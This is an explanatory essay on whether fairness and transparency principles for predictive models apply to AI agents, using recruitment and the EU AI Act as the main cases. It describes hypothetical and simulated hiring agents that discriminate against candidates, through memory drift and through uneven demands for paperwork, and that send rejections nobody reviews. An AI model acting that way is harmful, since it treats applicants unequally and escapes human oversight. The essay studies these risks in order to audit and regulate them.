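# Do fairness and transparency principles designed for predictive models transfer to AI agents?

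## What the principles asked of a predictive model, and how an agent differs

Fairness, transparency and accountability are principles for systems that help decide what happens to people. Researchers developed most of the technical content of these principles in the 2010s with predictive models in mind. A predictive model maps data about a case to one score or label, which a person or rule then uses to make a decision. For example, a bank acts on a loan applicant's credit score, or a judge acts on a defendant's risk category.

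An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing actions and using tools with limited human involvement. It may search a database, write to a stranger and change its plan based on the reply. Whether the older principles transfer to such a system matters in practice because employers, lenders and public bodies have audits, documents and legal duties that developed for predictive scores, and employers at least are now giving agents parts of the same work. If the old checks carry over, the task is mostly to apply and enforce them. If they do not, an employer could pass every check and still treat applicants unfairly in a step that nobody measured.

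### Three ways to compare two groups

A group fairness metric is a statistic that compares a system's decisions or errors across groups, in practice usually sexes or races. For example, an employer might use a model to sort job applicants. Y is 1 if an applicant is qualified and 0 if not, Ŷ is 1 if the model selects the applicant, and G is the applicant's group, A or B.

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

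P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

This means the model selects the same share of applicants from each group. A looser version, known in US employment law as the four-fifths rule, allows a gap as long as the lower selection rate is at least 80% of the higher one.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds instead, which compares like with like:

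P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

For y = 1, this means that qualified applicants have the same chance of selection in both groups (equal true positive rates). For y = 0, it means the same for unqualified applicants (equal false positive rates).

Predictive parity turns the condition round and starts from the people whom the model selected:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

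A selected applicant is then equally likely to be qualified whichever group he or she comes from.

All three seem reasonable, but a small example shows that they can conflict. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 are qualified in A and 20 in B, and the model has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
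| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 16 |
| All selected | 50 | 32 |
| Qualified share of the selected | 80% | 50% |

The model satisfies equalised odds by construction, but it fails demographic parity and predictive parity. It selects 50% of group A and 32% of group B, a ratio of 0.64, which would also break the four-fifths rule. Its positive predictions are correct 80% of the time for group A and 50% of the time for group B.

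Suppose the employer wants to raise the share of people selected from group B who are qualified to 80%. If the model still selects 16 of the group's 20 qualified applicants, it can select only 4 of the 80 unqualified ones. The false positive rate is then 0.05 in group B and 0.2 in group A, which violates equalised odds, and the gap in selections widens to 50 from group A against 20 from group B. If the employer instead applies demographic parity and selects 50 people from each group, at least 30 of the 50 from group B will be unqualified, because the group has only 20 qualified applicants. Selecting 32 from each group would exclude at least 18 of group A's 50 qualified applicants.

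Other numbers would give the same trouble. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the relation that causes it:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, meaning the share of the group that is qualified; PPV is the qualified share of the people selected; FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. Group A's numbers give 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 and group B's give 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2, as they should. If PPV is equal across groups and p is not, FPR and FNR cannot both be equal as well. (The algebra does leave a corner case: a model that never selects an unqualified person has a PPV of 1 and an FPR of 0 in every group.)

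The dispute behind this formula was about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the vendor, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. The data supported both claims. Among the 6,150 Florida defendants whose records Chouldechova reanalysed, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended. With base rates that far apart, a tool with predictive parity must have unequal error rates.

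*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a companion result for scores rather than yes-or-no selections. The result concerns three conditions. Calibration within groups means, for example, that 70% of the people who score 0.7 in each group turn out to be qualified. Balance for the positive class means that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class means the same for unqualified people. All three can hold together only if the model predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates. Even for them to hold approximately, the data must come close to one of those two cases. The theorem covers any method of turning a person's features into a score, including a panel of human experts, so it also applies to an agent that scores applicants by reading their CVs.

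No mathematical result determines which fairness criterion to give up. Hardt and colleagues criticized demographic parity because an employer can satisfy it by selecting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other at the same rate, and because it rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ between groups. Chouldechova set it aside for criminal justice but considered it well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions. The choice of criterion for hiring therefore remains open, and it is primarily ethical and legal.

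The three metrics are also all what Hardt and colleagues call "oblivious", meaning that they depend only on the joint distribution of outcome, group and decision. This shared property matters more for agents than the conflict between the metrics. An auditor needs a table with one row per person and three columns, and can ignore how the model reached its decisions. That made the metrics usable on commercial systems whose workings the vendor kept secret. However, each row must contain a single decision, and most metrics require it to be yes or no. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) surveys twenty fairness measures, of which seventeen assume a binary label and most handle only one sensitive attribute at a time.

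### Explanation, documentation and a party that must answer

One meaning of transparency in this setting was an explanation of a single output, such as why an applicant got a particular score. The standard method was feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the responsibility for the output. LIME, a widely used tool, fits a simple model that approximates the complicated one for inputs close to the case being explained. SHAP, the best-known alternative, takes the difference between a person's score and the average score and divides it among the inputs, using a rule that game theorists devised for sharing a payoff among players. An applicant who scored 0.4 where the average is 0.6 might learn that a short work history accounts for 0.15 of the shortfall and a missing certificate for 0.05. Some legal systems now give people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

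The other part of transparency was public documentation of the model as a whole. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release a one- or two-page record with every trained model. A model card names the developer and version, lists intended and out-of-scope uses, describes the evaluation data, and reports performance separately by group and by combinations of groups. A 1976 lawsuit against General Motors shows why the combinations matter. The judges concluded that the company could not have discriminated against black women because it hired many women as secretaries and many black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. Mitchell and colleagues intended the cards for engineers, regulators and others, including the people a model affects, who might use a card to seek a remedy. The format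 works best for a model with few enough uses to list and behaviour stable enough to measure before release.

Accountability is harder to document because it is a relationship between parties. The usual starting point is the definition in Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a work of public administration scholarship. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, an auditor or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, the possibility of sanctions distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. Transparency falls short of accountability on this definition, since a company can publish a great deal without any body scrutinising it. An employer that posts a model card on its website has been transparent, but to be accountable it must also answer to a body such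 as a tribunal that can make it justify its rejections and order it to pay.

Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, applied this definition to AI and tied it to delegation. When someone delegates a task, accountability limits what the other party may do with the power it receives. Any workable scheme has to specify who answers, to whom, about what, by which standards, through what procedure and with what consequences. They concede that AI systems make it difficult to specify who answers. Biased data, a programmer's error and a customer's misuse can combine to cause one bad outcome, and when many people contributed, it may be impossible to identify who is responsible. Scoring models already had this problem, but in the simple case the institution that bought the model and acted on its score was an obvious candidate.

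### From one output to a trajectory

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, put the difference between the two kinds of system into notation. A static predictor is a function, y = f(x), with data going in and one output coming out. A run of an agent is a trajectory:

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

Here s_t is the agent's state at step t, a_t is the action it takes, o_t is the observation that comes back, and T is the last step.

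An agent produces the sequence of actions in a loop. A scaffold is the software that gives a language model instructions, tools and memory, and so makes it an agent. At each step, the scaffold assembles a text containing the goal, what has happened so far and the available tools. The model uses this text to generate the next step, often a tool call, which uses outside software to do something such as search a database or send an email. The scaffold executes the call and adds the result to the text for the next step. This repeats until the model treats the task as finished, reaches a limit or hands the task to a person. Every action therefore depends on what came before it. Language models also usually choose their words with some randomness, so two runs from the same instruction can diverge early and end differently.

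Suppose a logistics firm uses an agent to recruit a warehouse manager. The firm is the agent's principal, the organisation it acts for. The starting state s₀ holds the job description and the firm's notes on earlier hires. The agent's first action is a tool call that searches a professional network for people with five years' experience within commuting distance, and the observation is a list of 340 profiles. The agent writes to 60 of them and requests a CV and a safety certificate. Over the next two days, 38 reply. The agent reads their documents, ranks them, books interviews with the top 6 through the firm's calendar, and sends rejections to the other 32. The firm keeps a trace, the stored record of a trajectory. The trace may be incomplete, and it may include reasoning that the agent wrote down along the way.

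Products on the market already do much of this. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, according to the newsletter ERE Weekly, turns job descriptions and a recruiter's notes into a list of qualifications, matches them to profiles, helps write messages and can pre-screen candidates. When LinkedIn announced a second version in autumn 2026, it said that over 20,000 companies were using its hiring agents. By the company's figures, recruiters who use the assistant review 83% fewer profiles and are four times more likely to contact a candidate it found than one from a traditional search. The pre-screening takes a median of six minutes. These are marketing numbers, but they matter for fairness because, if they are even roughly right, the software now largely determines which candidates a recruiter looks at.

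The new version also carries information from one search to the next. *LinkedIn updates its AI-powered hiring bot* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that a recruiter who asks for a product manager may now get one who lives near the office, has worked in retail and is in mid-career, because the recruiter's past hires fitted that description, even though the recruiter did not state those criteria for this job. LinkedIn presents its product as a help to human recruiters, whereas the invented agent has more autonomy because it sends the rejections itself.

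### What the older tools took for granted

The metrics, explanations and documents all presuppose a single output. In the warehouse search, a candidate's chances depended on the search terms, the choice of 60 people to contact, the documents the agent requested and the ranking. Chouldechova could calculate the harm from unequal error rates because, in the sentencing policy the paper considers, one rule turns one score into one penalty. The expected gap in penalty between defendants of two groups is the difference between the maximum and minimum sentence, multiplied by the difference in their chances of a high-risk label. No single calculation of that kind covers the warehouse search, and the whole process can be unfair even if each step looks fair. Explanation poses a similar problem. Chaduvula and colleagues point out that which inputs influenced an output is a well-posed question for a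 static predictor, and one that attribution can be used to answer, but the question for an agent is why it took a particular action at a particular moment rather than another available one.

A selection rate also needs a denominator. The older work could use everyone who had applied, but the recruiting agent's own choices decided who became an applicant. The agent found 340 people, wrote to 60 and heard from 38. The six interviews are 16% of the people who replied and under 2% of the people it found, and a comparison between groups could give a different result at each stage. Hutchinson notes that Hiring Assistant 2 shows recruiters how receptive a candidate is likely to be, based on signals such as platform activity and past replies to messages. A recruiter or agent that writes first to responsive people will reach fewer of those who are seldom online, and a metric computed only on applicants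 would not show their absence.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, raises two further objections that apply with some force here, although the thesis is about algorithmic systems in general. The first is that fairness research tended to treat people as isolated data points, whereas in a ranking each candidate's place depends on everyone else's. The second is that auditors tended to compute one figure and compare it with a fixed threshold. For small groups this often means flagging noise, and a run that ends in six interviews provides a very small sample.

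Equalised odds and predictive parity also can't be computed without the outcome Y. Hardt and colleagues assume data in which every person's true outcome is recorded. Even for scoring models, this was unrealistic in hiring, because an employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have done. With an agent, it can be unclear what the correct outcome would be, such as whether it was right to ask one candidate for a second document and not another. Chaduvula and colleagues define success and failure for the whole trajectory. That definition works for judging whether the firm got its warehouse manager, but it gives no label for how each of the 340 people should have been treated along the way.

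A person also typically used a scoring model's output to make the decision. Kleinberg and colleagues describe risk scores in court and in medicine as input to a human expert's decision, and much of the thinking about accountability relied on that expert, who could overrule the score and answer questions about it afterwards. The recruiting agent may send 32 rejections without anyone at the firm reading them. In the trade press, Onrec's *AI agents are entering recruitment. Where should human judgement begin?* (2026) separates drafting a message from deciding who receives it, and advises employers to settle in advance which actions need a person to stop and check. How much of the older framework still applies depends partly on which actions employers choose to have checked when they set up the agent, and that could differ between firms.

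The last assumption is that there are two parties, an institution and a decision subject, meaning a person about whom the model decides. Job candidates are still decision subjects when an agent ranks them. But the agent also deals with counterparties, the people or agents it encounters on its principal's behalf, such as a former boss giving a reference, a candidate negotiating a starting date, or an agent that applies and negotiates for the candidate. A principle that requires an institution to treat its applicants alike gives little guidance on how the employer's agent and the candidate's agent should treat each other, since they represent different parties. There may also be several companies on the employer's side. One may have trained the language model, another written the scaffold and another supplied the search tool, so a rejected candidate could complain to any of several organizations.

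People who accept most of these differences still draw different conclusions from them. Some think the duties that already bind an employer or a lender cover whatever its agents do, because those duties apply to the decision regardless of the technology used to make it. Others think the concepts of fairness and transparency still apply, provided that auditors assess an agent's whole trajectory instead of a single output. A third group thinks that acting on someone's behalf, over many steps and with little supervision, raises problems that none of the existing principles address. The most sceptical think the principles had already failed for predictive models and would fail for agents too.

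## The view that existing duties already cover agents

Suppose the logistics firm rejected a woman in 2019 because its scoring model marked down gaps in employment, and in 2026 its agent rejects another woman for the same reason. People who think existing duties already cover agents hold that both women have the same complaint against the same employer. The duty not to discriminate concerns what an employer does to an applicant, and the employer cannot escape it by changing its software. If changing software removed the duty, the firm would have a legal incentive to buy whichever system it supervises least.

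On this view, fairness and transparency rules transfer to agents because lawmakers never tied them to one technology, and the remaining task is to apply and enforce them. The EU's AI Act is a hard test of this claim because it entered into force in August 2024, before agents were in wide use, and goes into much more technical detail than ordinary discrimination law.

### The AI Act's definition and nine kinds of agent

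The EU AI Act does not define an agent. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, argue that legislators left the term out deliberately, regulating AI systems by function so that they would not have to revise the definition whenever designs changed. Under the Act, an AI system is a machine-based system designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. It may adapt after deployment, and it infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as recommendations or decisions, "that can influence physical or virtual environments".

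Nannini and colleagues find that an agent meets every element of this definition. The warehouse agent works for days between instructions, adjusts its plan based on replies, and infers from a job description whom to contact. Its emails and calendar bookings also influence an environment more directly than a credit score, which has no effect until someone acts on it.

Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a system's class depends on its use. Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine kinds and list the legislation that each one triggers. On the high-risk class, their mapping comes out as follows:

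| Kind of agent | High-risk under the AI Act? |
| --- | --- |
| Recruitment | Yes |
| Healthcare | Yes, as a medical device |
| Customer service | Only if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions |
| Finance and accounting | Only if it assesses creditworthiness |
| IT operations | Only if it manages critical infrastructure |
| Research | Not unless it feeds into high-risk decisions |
| Coding | No high-risk trigger listed |
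| Sales and marketing | No high-risk trigger listed |
| Personal assistant | No high-risk trigger listed |

Nearly all of these agents share one design, a language model that calls tools, yet one that screens CVs is subject to the full set of high-risk duties, while one that summarises meetings only has to meet transparency rules, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also applies to almost all of them. This pattern is good evidence for the view, because the duties depend on what the agent does to people and hardly at all on how it works. Nannini and colleagues therefore tell providers to start by listing everything the agent can do to the outside world, which data and systems it uses, and whose rights it could affect. For the warehouse search, that list would include all 340 people whose profiles the agent found.

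### The recruiting agent as a high-risk system

Point 4(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, interpret this broadly. Under them, recruitment starts when someone identifies potential applicants, for instance by searching a database. One example in the guidelines, very close to the warehouse agent, is a tool that searches professional sites for people who match a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist. The Commission classes this tool as high-risk and allows it no exemption.

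The agent's choice of 60 people out of 340 therefore falls within the regulated activity, even though none of the 340 had applied. EU discrimination law already covered this stage of hiring. In the *Feryn* case of 2008, the Court of Justice held that an employer's discriminatory statements about prospective employees amounted to discrimination even without a formal recruitment procedure. This partly answers the worry that an agent decides who becomes an applicant, because the duty covers people who never applied. An auditor who wants to compute a selection rate still has to decide whom to count in the denominator.

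A vendor might try to avoid the high-risk class by splitting the agent into modules. The Act lets providers exempt systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and a module that converts CVs into a standard format could qualify on its own. In April, Nannini and colleagues considered it an open question whether an agent that delegates to three specialised sub-agents is one AI system or four. For classification, the Commission's draft counts several components as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. It explicitly extends this rule to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

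Adding a human reviewer does not change the agent's risk class either. If a manager at the firm had to approve each of the 32 rejections, the agent would still be high-risk, because its purpose would be the same. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), from the legal blog Data Protection Report, says there is no human-in-the-loop exemption.

The provider, the company that develops the agent and puts it on the market, must then manage risks throughout the agent's life, check its datasets for bias, build in logging and human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The deployer, here the logistics firm, must tell candidates about the AI and assign competent people to oversee it. In some cases it must also give candidates an explanation.

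None of these high-risk duties binds anyone yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but in June 2026 the European Parliament and Council adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to Annex III uses such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Nannini and colleagues wrote before the amendment, so their advice that companies plan for August 2026 is out of date. For now, a rejected candidate has to rely on discrimination law and the GDPR.

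### A manager asks a general-purpose assistant

Now suppose the firm never bought a recruiting agent. A manager gives 38 CVs to the general-purpose assistant the office uses for everything else and asks it to pick six people and write to the rest. The candidates are in the same position as before. But the AI Act classifies a system by its "intended purpose", defined as the use the provider intends, as set out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider of this assistant may never have mentioned hiring in any of these.

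Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an assistant is high-risk if the provider's materials present it as useful for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues instead that users of tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot define the intended purpose, because they determine the specific use. This accurately describes how people use these tools at work, but it is hard to reconcile with a statutory definition that refers to the provider's intentions.

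On the Commission's reading, the logistics firm's duties depend on how the vendor describes the assistant's uses. If the vendor advertises it for any office task, the vendor is the provider of a high-risk system and the firm is only a deployer. If the vendor has clearly excluded hiring, the manager's one-sentence request may change the system's intended purpose, which would make the firm the provider. The firm would then need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when a deployer becomes a provider, and it isn't obvious that a single prompt should be enough.

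Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under the 2026 amendment, the original provider must now supply documentation, details of known limitations and access for testing to a company that has become a provider in this way. But this duty lapses if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The same exclusion could therefore shift the duties to the firm and release the vendor from helping the firm meet them.

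Nannini and colleagues had noticed the underlying dilemma before the draft appeared. A company that sells a general-purpose agent platform can either exclude uses in hiring, credit and healthcare through both contracts and technical restrictions, or build the platform to meet the strictest rules that its customers' uses might trigger. Nannini and colleagues doubt that a general disclaimer would survive scrutiny if the platform's tools make high-risk uses trivially easy.

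This case somewhat weakens the claim that duties follow the effect on the person. Discrimination law does follow the effect, and the rejected candidates could bring the same claim against the firm whichever tool the manager used. But the AI Act's duties to test and document a system in advance depend on its intended purpose, so two candidates could have identical claims even though only one of them may have been assessed with a tool that was checked for bias. The uncertainty also extends beyond unusual cases. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study by the appliedAI Initiative, done before the Act was adopted, in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

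The Commission's draft may still change, and even the final guidelines will not bind the courts. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

### What European regulators have said about agents

European regulators have mostly agreed that existing duties apply to agents. Nannini and colleagues report that the Spanish data protection authority published 71 pages of guidance on agents and the GDPR on 18 February 2026. Its central point is that an organisation that deploys an agent and decides its purpose remains legally responsible for the personal data the agent handles, however autonomous the agent is. The Dutch authority warned in the same month that organisations are fully accountable for highly autonomous agents with broad access to their systems.

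The Spanish guidance also includes a practical test, which the authority took from security engineering. An agent should not do all three of these things without human oversight: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and take autonomous action that affects people. The warehouse agent reads documents from strangers, handles candidates' personal data and sends rejections, so it probably fails the test. Engineers devised the test to stop attackers from planting instructions in the text an agent reads, but following it here would also have a person oversee the agent's rejections.

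The European Data Protection Supervisor has described agentic AI as systems that pursue goals, rather than isolated tasks, with limited human interaction. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, accepts that an agent will usually be an AI system. It regards the AI Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities as particularly relevant to agents. In early 2026, though, it still called its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and had issued no dedicated guidance. The Commission's draft on classification, which came later, settles some questions about which agents are high-risk but does not explain how the provider of a high-risk agent should comply.

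Technical standards are supposed to fill in that part. A company that follows them is legally presumed to meet the Act's requirements. Nannini and colleagues identify three features of agents that the draft standards do not cover: delegation from one agent to another, memory that builds up across sessions, and the discovery of new tools during a run.

### The objection that the Act regulates bounded artefacts

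Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents are AI systems under the Act, but dispute how well its duties fit them. In their account, the Act regulates discrete models and systems whose risks a company can identify before sale and assign to a particular party, while an agent's risks depend on the tools, permissions and surroundings it gets later. The Act also requires accuracy, which presupposes a correct answer. In their example, an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities, and no single allocation is unambiguously right.

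They find the Act lacking on two kinds of equity, one of which is access to the benefits of agents. People with money and digital skills may gain most from software that does valuable work for them, and the Act mainly encourages wider access through measures such as voluntary codes of conduct and non-binding statements about accessible design.

The other kind is fair treatment in decisions, where the Act does impose binding duties. The main one for deployers is to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which sets out who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs. But this duty covers only public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. A private logistics firm recruiting a warehouse manager, for example, does not have to do an assessment.

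Gardhouse and colleagues add that the assessment would work poorly for agents even where the Act requires it, because a deployer carries it out once or at intervals while the agent may keep changing. The deployer must update it when circumstances change, but that helps only if someone notices. They see similar problems in the deployer's other duties, since monitoring depends largely on the provider's instructions and logging has no explicit focus on equity. The requirement for representative input data also seems to call for one check at deployment, although they concede some room for a more dynamic reading.

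The provider's duty to look for bias centres on datasets. The Act permits providers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias, on the assumption that they will bring the data in, measure the bias and then delete the data. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that detection has to be continuous for an agent that adapts to new tasks, and they expect this to be very difficult in practice. The company that trained the underlying model may have no specific duty to look for bias. The code of practice for the most advanced models requires developers to assess four named risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), and discrimination is not among them.

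### Agents whose drift nobody can trace

Nannini and colleagues, who do most to show that the Act covers agents, also conclude that some agents cannot comply with it. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must assess whether it complies with the Act. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the earlier assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. It is hard to decide when an agent has undergone such a change.

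They say that an agent that picks tools from a documented list, or adapts to information within one session, has not undergone a substantial modification if the provider foresaw and tested that behaviour. An agent whose model weights change through learning after deployment may well have undergone one. The hardest case is unplanned drift, for example when stored memory gradually changes how the agent works. Suppose the warehouse agent keeps a record of whom the firm interviewed in past searches, and the firm tended to choose people who lived close to the depot. After twenty searches the agent may look only at nearby postcodes, which could exclude most members of some ethnic groups. Because no engineer changed the software, there was no new release that would have prompted anyone to repeat the tests.

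If a provider cannot detect such a change, it cannot show that the agent still behaves as it did when it was assessed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift fail the Act's requirements on logging, oversight, accuracy and monitoring, and so cannot lawfully go on the EU market. They described this as current law, but after the postponement these requirements will apply to recruiting agents only from December 2027.

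The conclusion applies only to untraceable drift, and the paper proposes a way to trace it. The provider would keep versioned snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies, compare its behaviour with the assessed baseline, and reassess the agent when the difference passes a threshold. The paper also warns that no one has yet published a validated method for measuring drift in multi-agent systems.

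Exhaustive testing before release isn't a realistic alternative. An agent with k tools can take up to kⁿ different paths in n steps, so six tools and ten steps allow about 60 million. The problem is somewhat less severe than this number makes it look, because testers can sample paths, just as they test a credit model on a sample of borrowers. But a lender can usually draw its sample from past applicants, whereas an agent's paths depend on its instructions, its memory and the replies it receives, which may be quite different a year after the test.

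### Are these only gaps in enforcement and detail?

Defenders of existing duties can reply that these objections concern enforcement and detail. Lawmakers can extend a list, the Commission can finish its guidelines, and standards bodies can add a chapter on memory. Defenders can also argue that an agent that cannot comply is not a counterexample, because the Act prohibits selling it for high-risk uses.

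This reply seems right for several of the objections. Private employers do not have to carry out the rights impact assessment whether they use an agent or a simple CV-scoring model, so that gap is not specific to agents, and legislators could close it by adding recruitment to the list. Weak enforcement is also a general problem. Providers of most high-risk systems assess their own conformity. A rejected candidate can complain to a national authority but cannot sue under the AI Act and has to use other EU law. A German draft law proposed 100 full-time staff for the national body, which would have to supervise far more than recruitment.

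The reply is weaker on human oversight. Nannini and colleagues argue that reviewing an irreversible action, such as an email to a third party, after the agent has taken it is not enough if the remaining risk to people's rights is unacceptable. A vendor could therefore add a step in which a manager confirms each rejection. But Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act as requiring providers to design and specify such measures without clearly obliging deployers to use them. The firm could perhaps turn the step off and still comply if it had assigned a competent person to oversee the agent. An amendment could fix this, but the agent would lose some of the autonomy for which the firm bought it.

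Tools the agent finds during a run are harder to deal with. The Act relies on written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. Nannini and colleagues point out that no such agreement can exist if the agent selects a tool that nobody knew about when the assessment was done. If the warehouse agent discovers an online service that rates candidates' reliability, the operator of that service may have no duty to explain how the ratings work. The provider could restrict the agent to an approved list, which would preserve the Act's scheme but make the agent less flexible.

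The reply is weakest on bias. A defender can point out that providers must manage risks to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, throughout the system's use. A provider that knew its agent had started to search only nearby postcodes could not ignore this just because the training data were balanced. But the Act's specific bias checks apply to datasets, and in this example the unfairness comes from searches, messages and remembered preferences. The logistics firm probably holds the records of these, and its monitoring duty depends on what the provider has instructed it to look for. The firm and the vendor could both carry out every specified check without comparing how the agent treated different groups among the 340 people it found.

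## The view that the concepts hold if the whole sequence of actions is assessed

Checking a dataset for bias would not show that the warehouse agent had asked one group of candidates for more paperwork than another. Some researchers would therefore measure the agent's requests as well. They think fairness still means comparable treatment for comparable people, and transparency still means that outsiders can find out how the treatment came about. In their view, auditors have to assess the agent's whole sequence of actions instead of a single output.

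*Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a paper on validating agents, gives the basic reason for assessing the whole sequence of actions: how an agent plans, escalates, recovers from errors and stops may matter independently of its final answer. Chaduvula and colleagues likewise shift transparency from attributing one output to explaining the whole trace.

### Rebuilding a group metric

To rebuild demographic parity for an agent, an auditor replaces the prediction Ŷ with a function f, which takes the trajectory τ and returns a number for each person i whom the agent dealt with:

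E[f_i(τ) | G_i = A] = E[f_i(τ) | G_i = B]

E stands for the average. If f_i is 1 when person i gets an interview and 0 otherwise, this is ordinary demographic parity. f_i could also be the number of documents the agent demanded from that person, the days they waited for an answer, or whether they had a chance to correct an error before being rejected. *Equal Improvability* (2022) proposed a related notion for scoring models, based on rejected people's chances of improving. The auditor can also apply equalised odds by comparing averages of f only among people with the same Y, such as qualified candidates.

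Suppose 100 people from each of two groups reply to the logistics firm's agent over a year. The agent interviews 30 from each group. Before choosing, it demands extra documents from 10 people in group A and 40 in group B, and each demand delays the answer by three days.

| Function of the trajectory | Group A | Group B | Parity? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share who get an interview | 30% | 30% | Yes |
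| Share who get a demand for extra documents | 10% | 40% | No |
| Average added delay | 0.3 days | 1.2 days | No |

An audit of interviews would find perfect parity, although people in group B were four times as likely to face a demand. If the good result is facing no demand, 90% of group A and 60% of group B got it. The ratio of 0.67 would fail a four-fifths test, although that rule is about selection rates. Nobody in this example lost an interview because of the demands, but in practice some people would probably give up.

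The closest evidence that agents behave like this comes from Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Gaps*. They took real CVs, varied details such as names, universities and career gaps while keeping experience and skills fixed, and gave them to simulated hiring committees of language-model agents. The simulations used three underlying models and produced 311,494 records. Hire rates for people with and without a career gap were close. But agents running on GPT-5.4-mini flagged gap-related concerns in their private assessments of 94% of candidates with a gap and 32% of those without one. In the British cases, committees using the same model favoured further investigation of 35.7% of black candidates and 30.5% of white ones. When a single agent decided, the two rates were nearly identical, both above 87%.

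One reason for caution is that the researchers' form asked the agents what they would like to investigate, but no agent investigated anything, so no candidate bore the burden of an investigation. Another is that the simulated committees seem to have been lenient. In the baseline runs of a later experiment, they hired about 93% of candidates, which leaves little room for hire rates to differ. *AgentFairBench* (2026) found no significant differences between groups in how often agents requested more information.

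The later experiment supports the view more strongly because it shows that the extra measurement can help reduce unfair burden. Zhao and colleagues wrote instructions aimed at the specific problems they had found, such as telling agents to apply one standard when requesting investigations. With these instructions, their combined measure of unfair burden fell by 72.3%, while the hire rate changed by 1.86 percentage points. A general reminder to avoid bias increased the burden by about 17%.

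*DUCX* (Xu, Jin and Li, 2026) found a similar pattern in agents that answer questions about chest X-rays. One of its metrics compares accuracy between groups only in cases where the agent used a particular tool. Another compares how often the agent moves from one tool to the next for men and for women. Overall accuracy gaps were smaller than the worst gaps for single tools, because the overall figure averages over many sequences of tools. The gap reached 50% with the segmentation tool, which outlines parts of the image.

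### Earlier work on fairness over time

Researchers were judging sequences of decisions well before language-model agents existed. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that a fair algorithm must never favour an action with a lower long-term reward over one with a higher long-term reward:

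if Q\*(s, a) ≥ Q\*(s, a′), then P(a | s) ≥ P(a′ | s)

Q\*(s, a) is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. In Jabbari and colleagues' hiring example, a firm that tries applicants from unfamiliar backgrounds may lose some productivity at first but end up with a stronger pool. A fairness definition based on immediate reward would forbid this.

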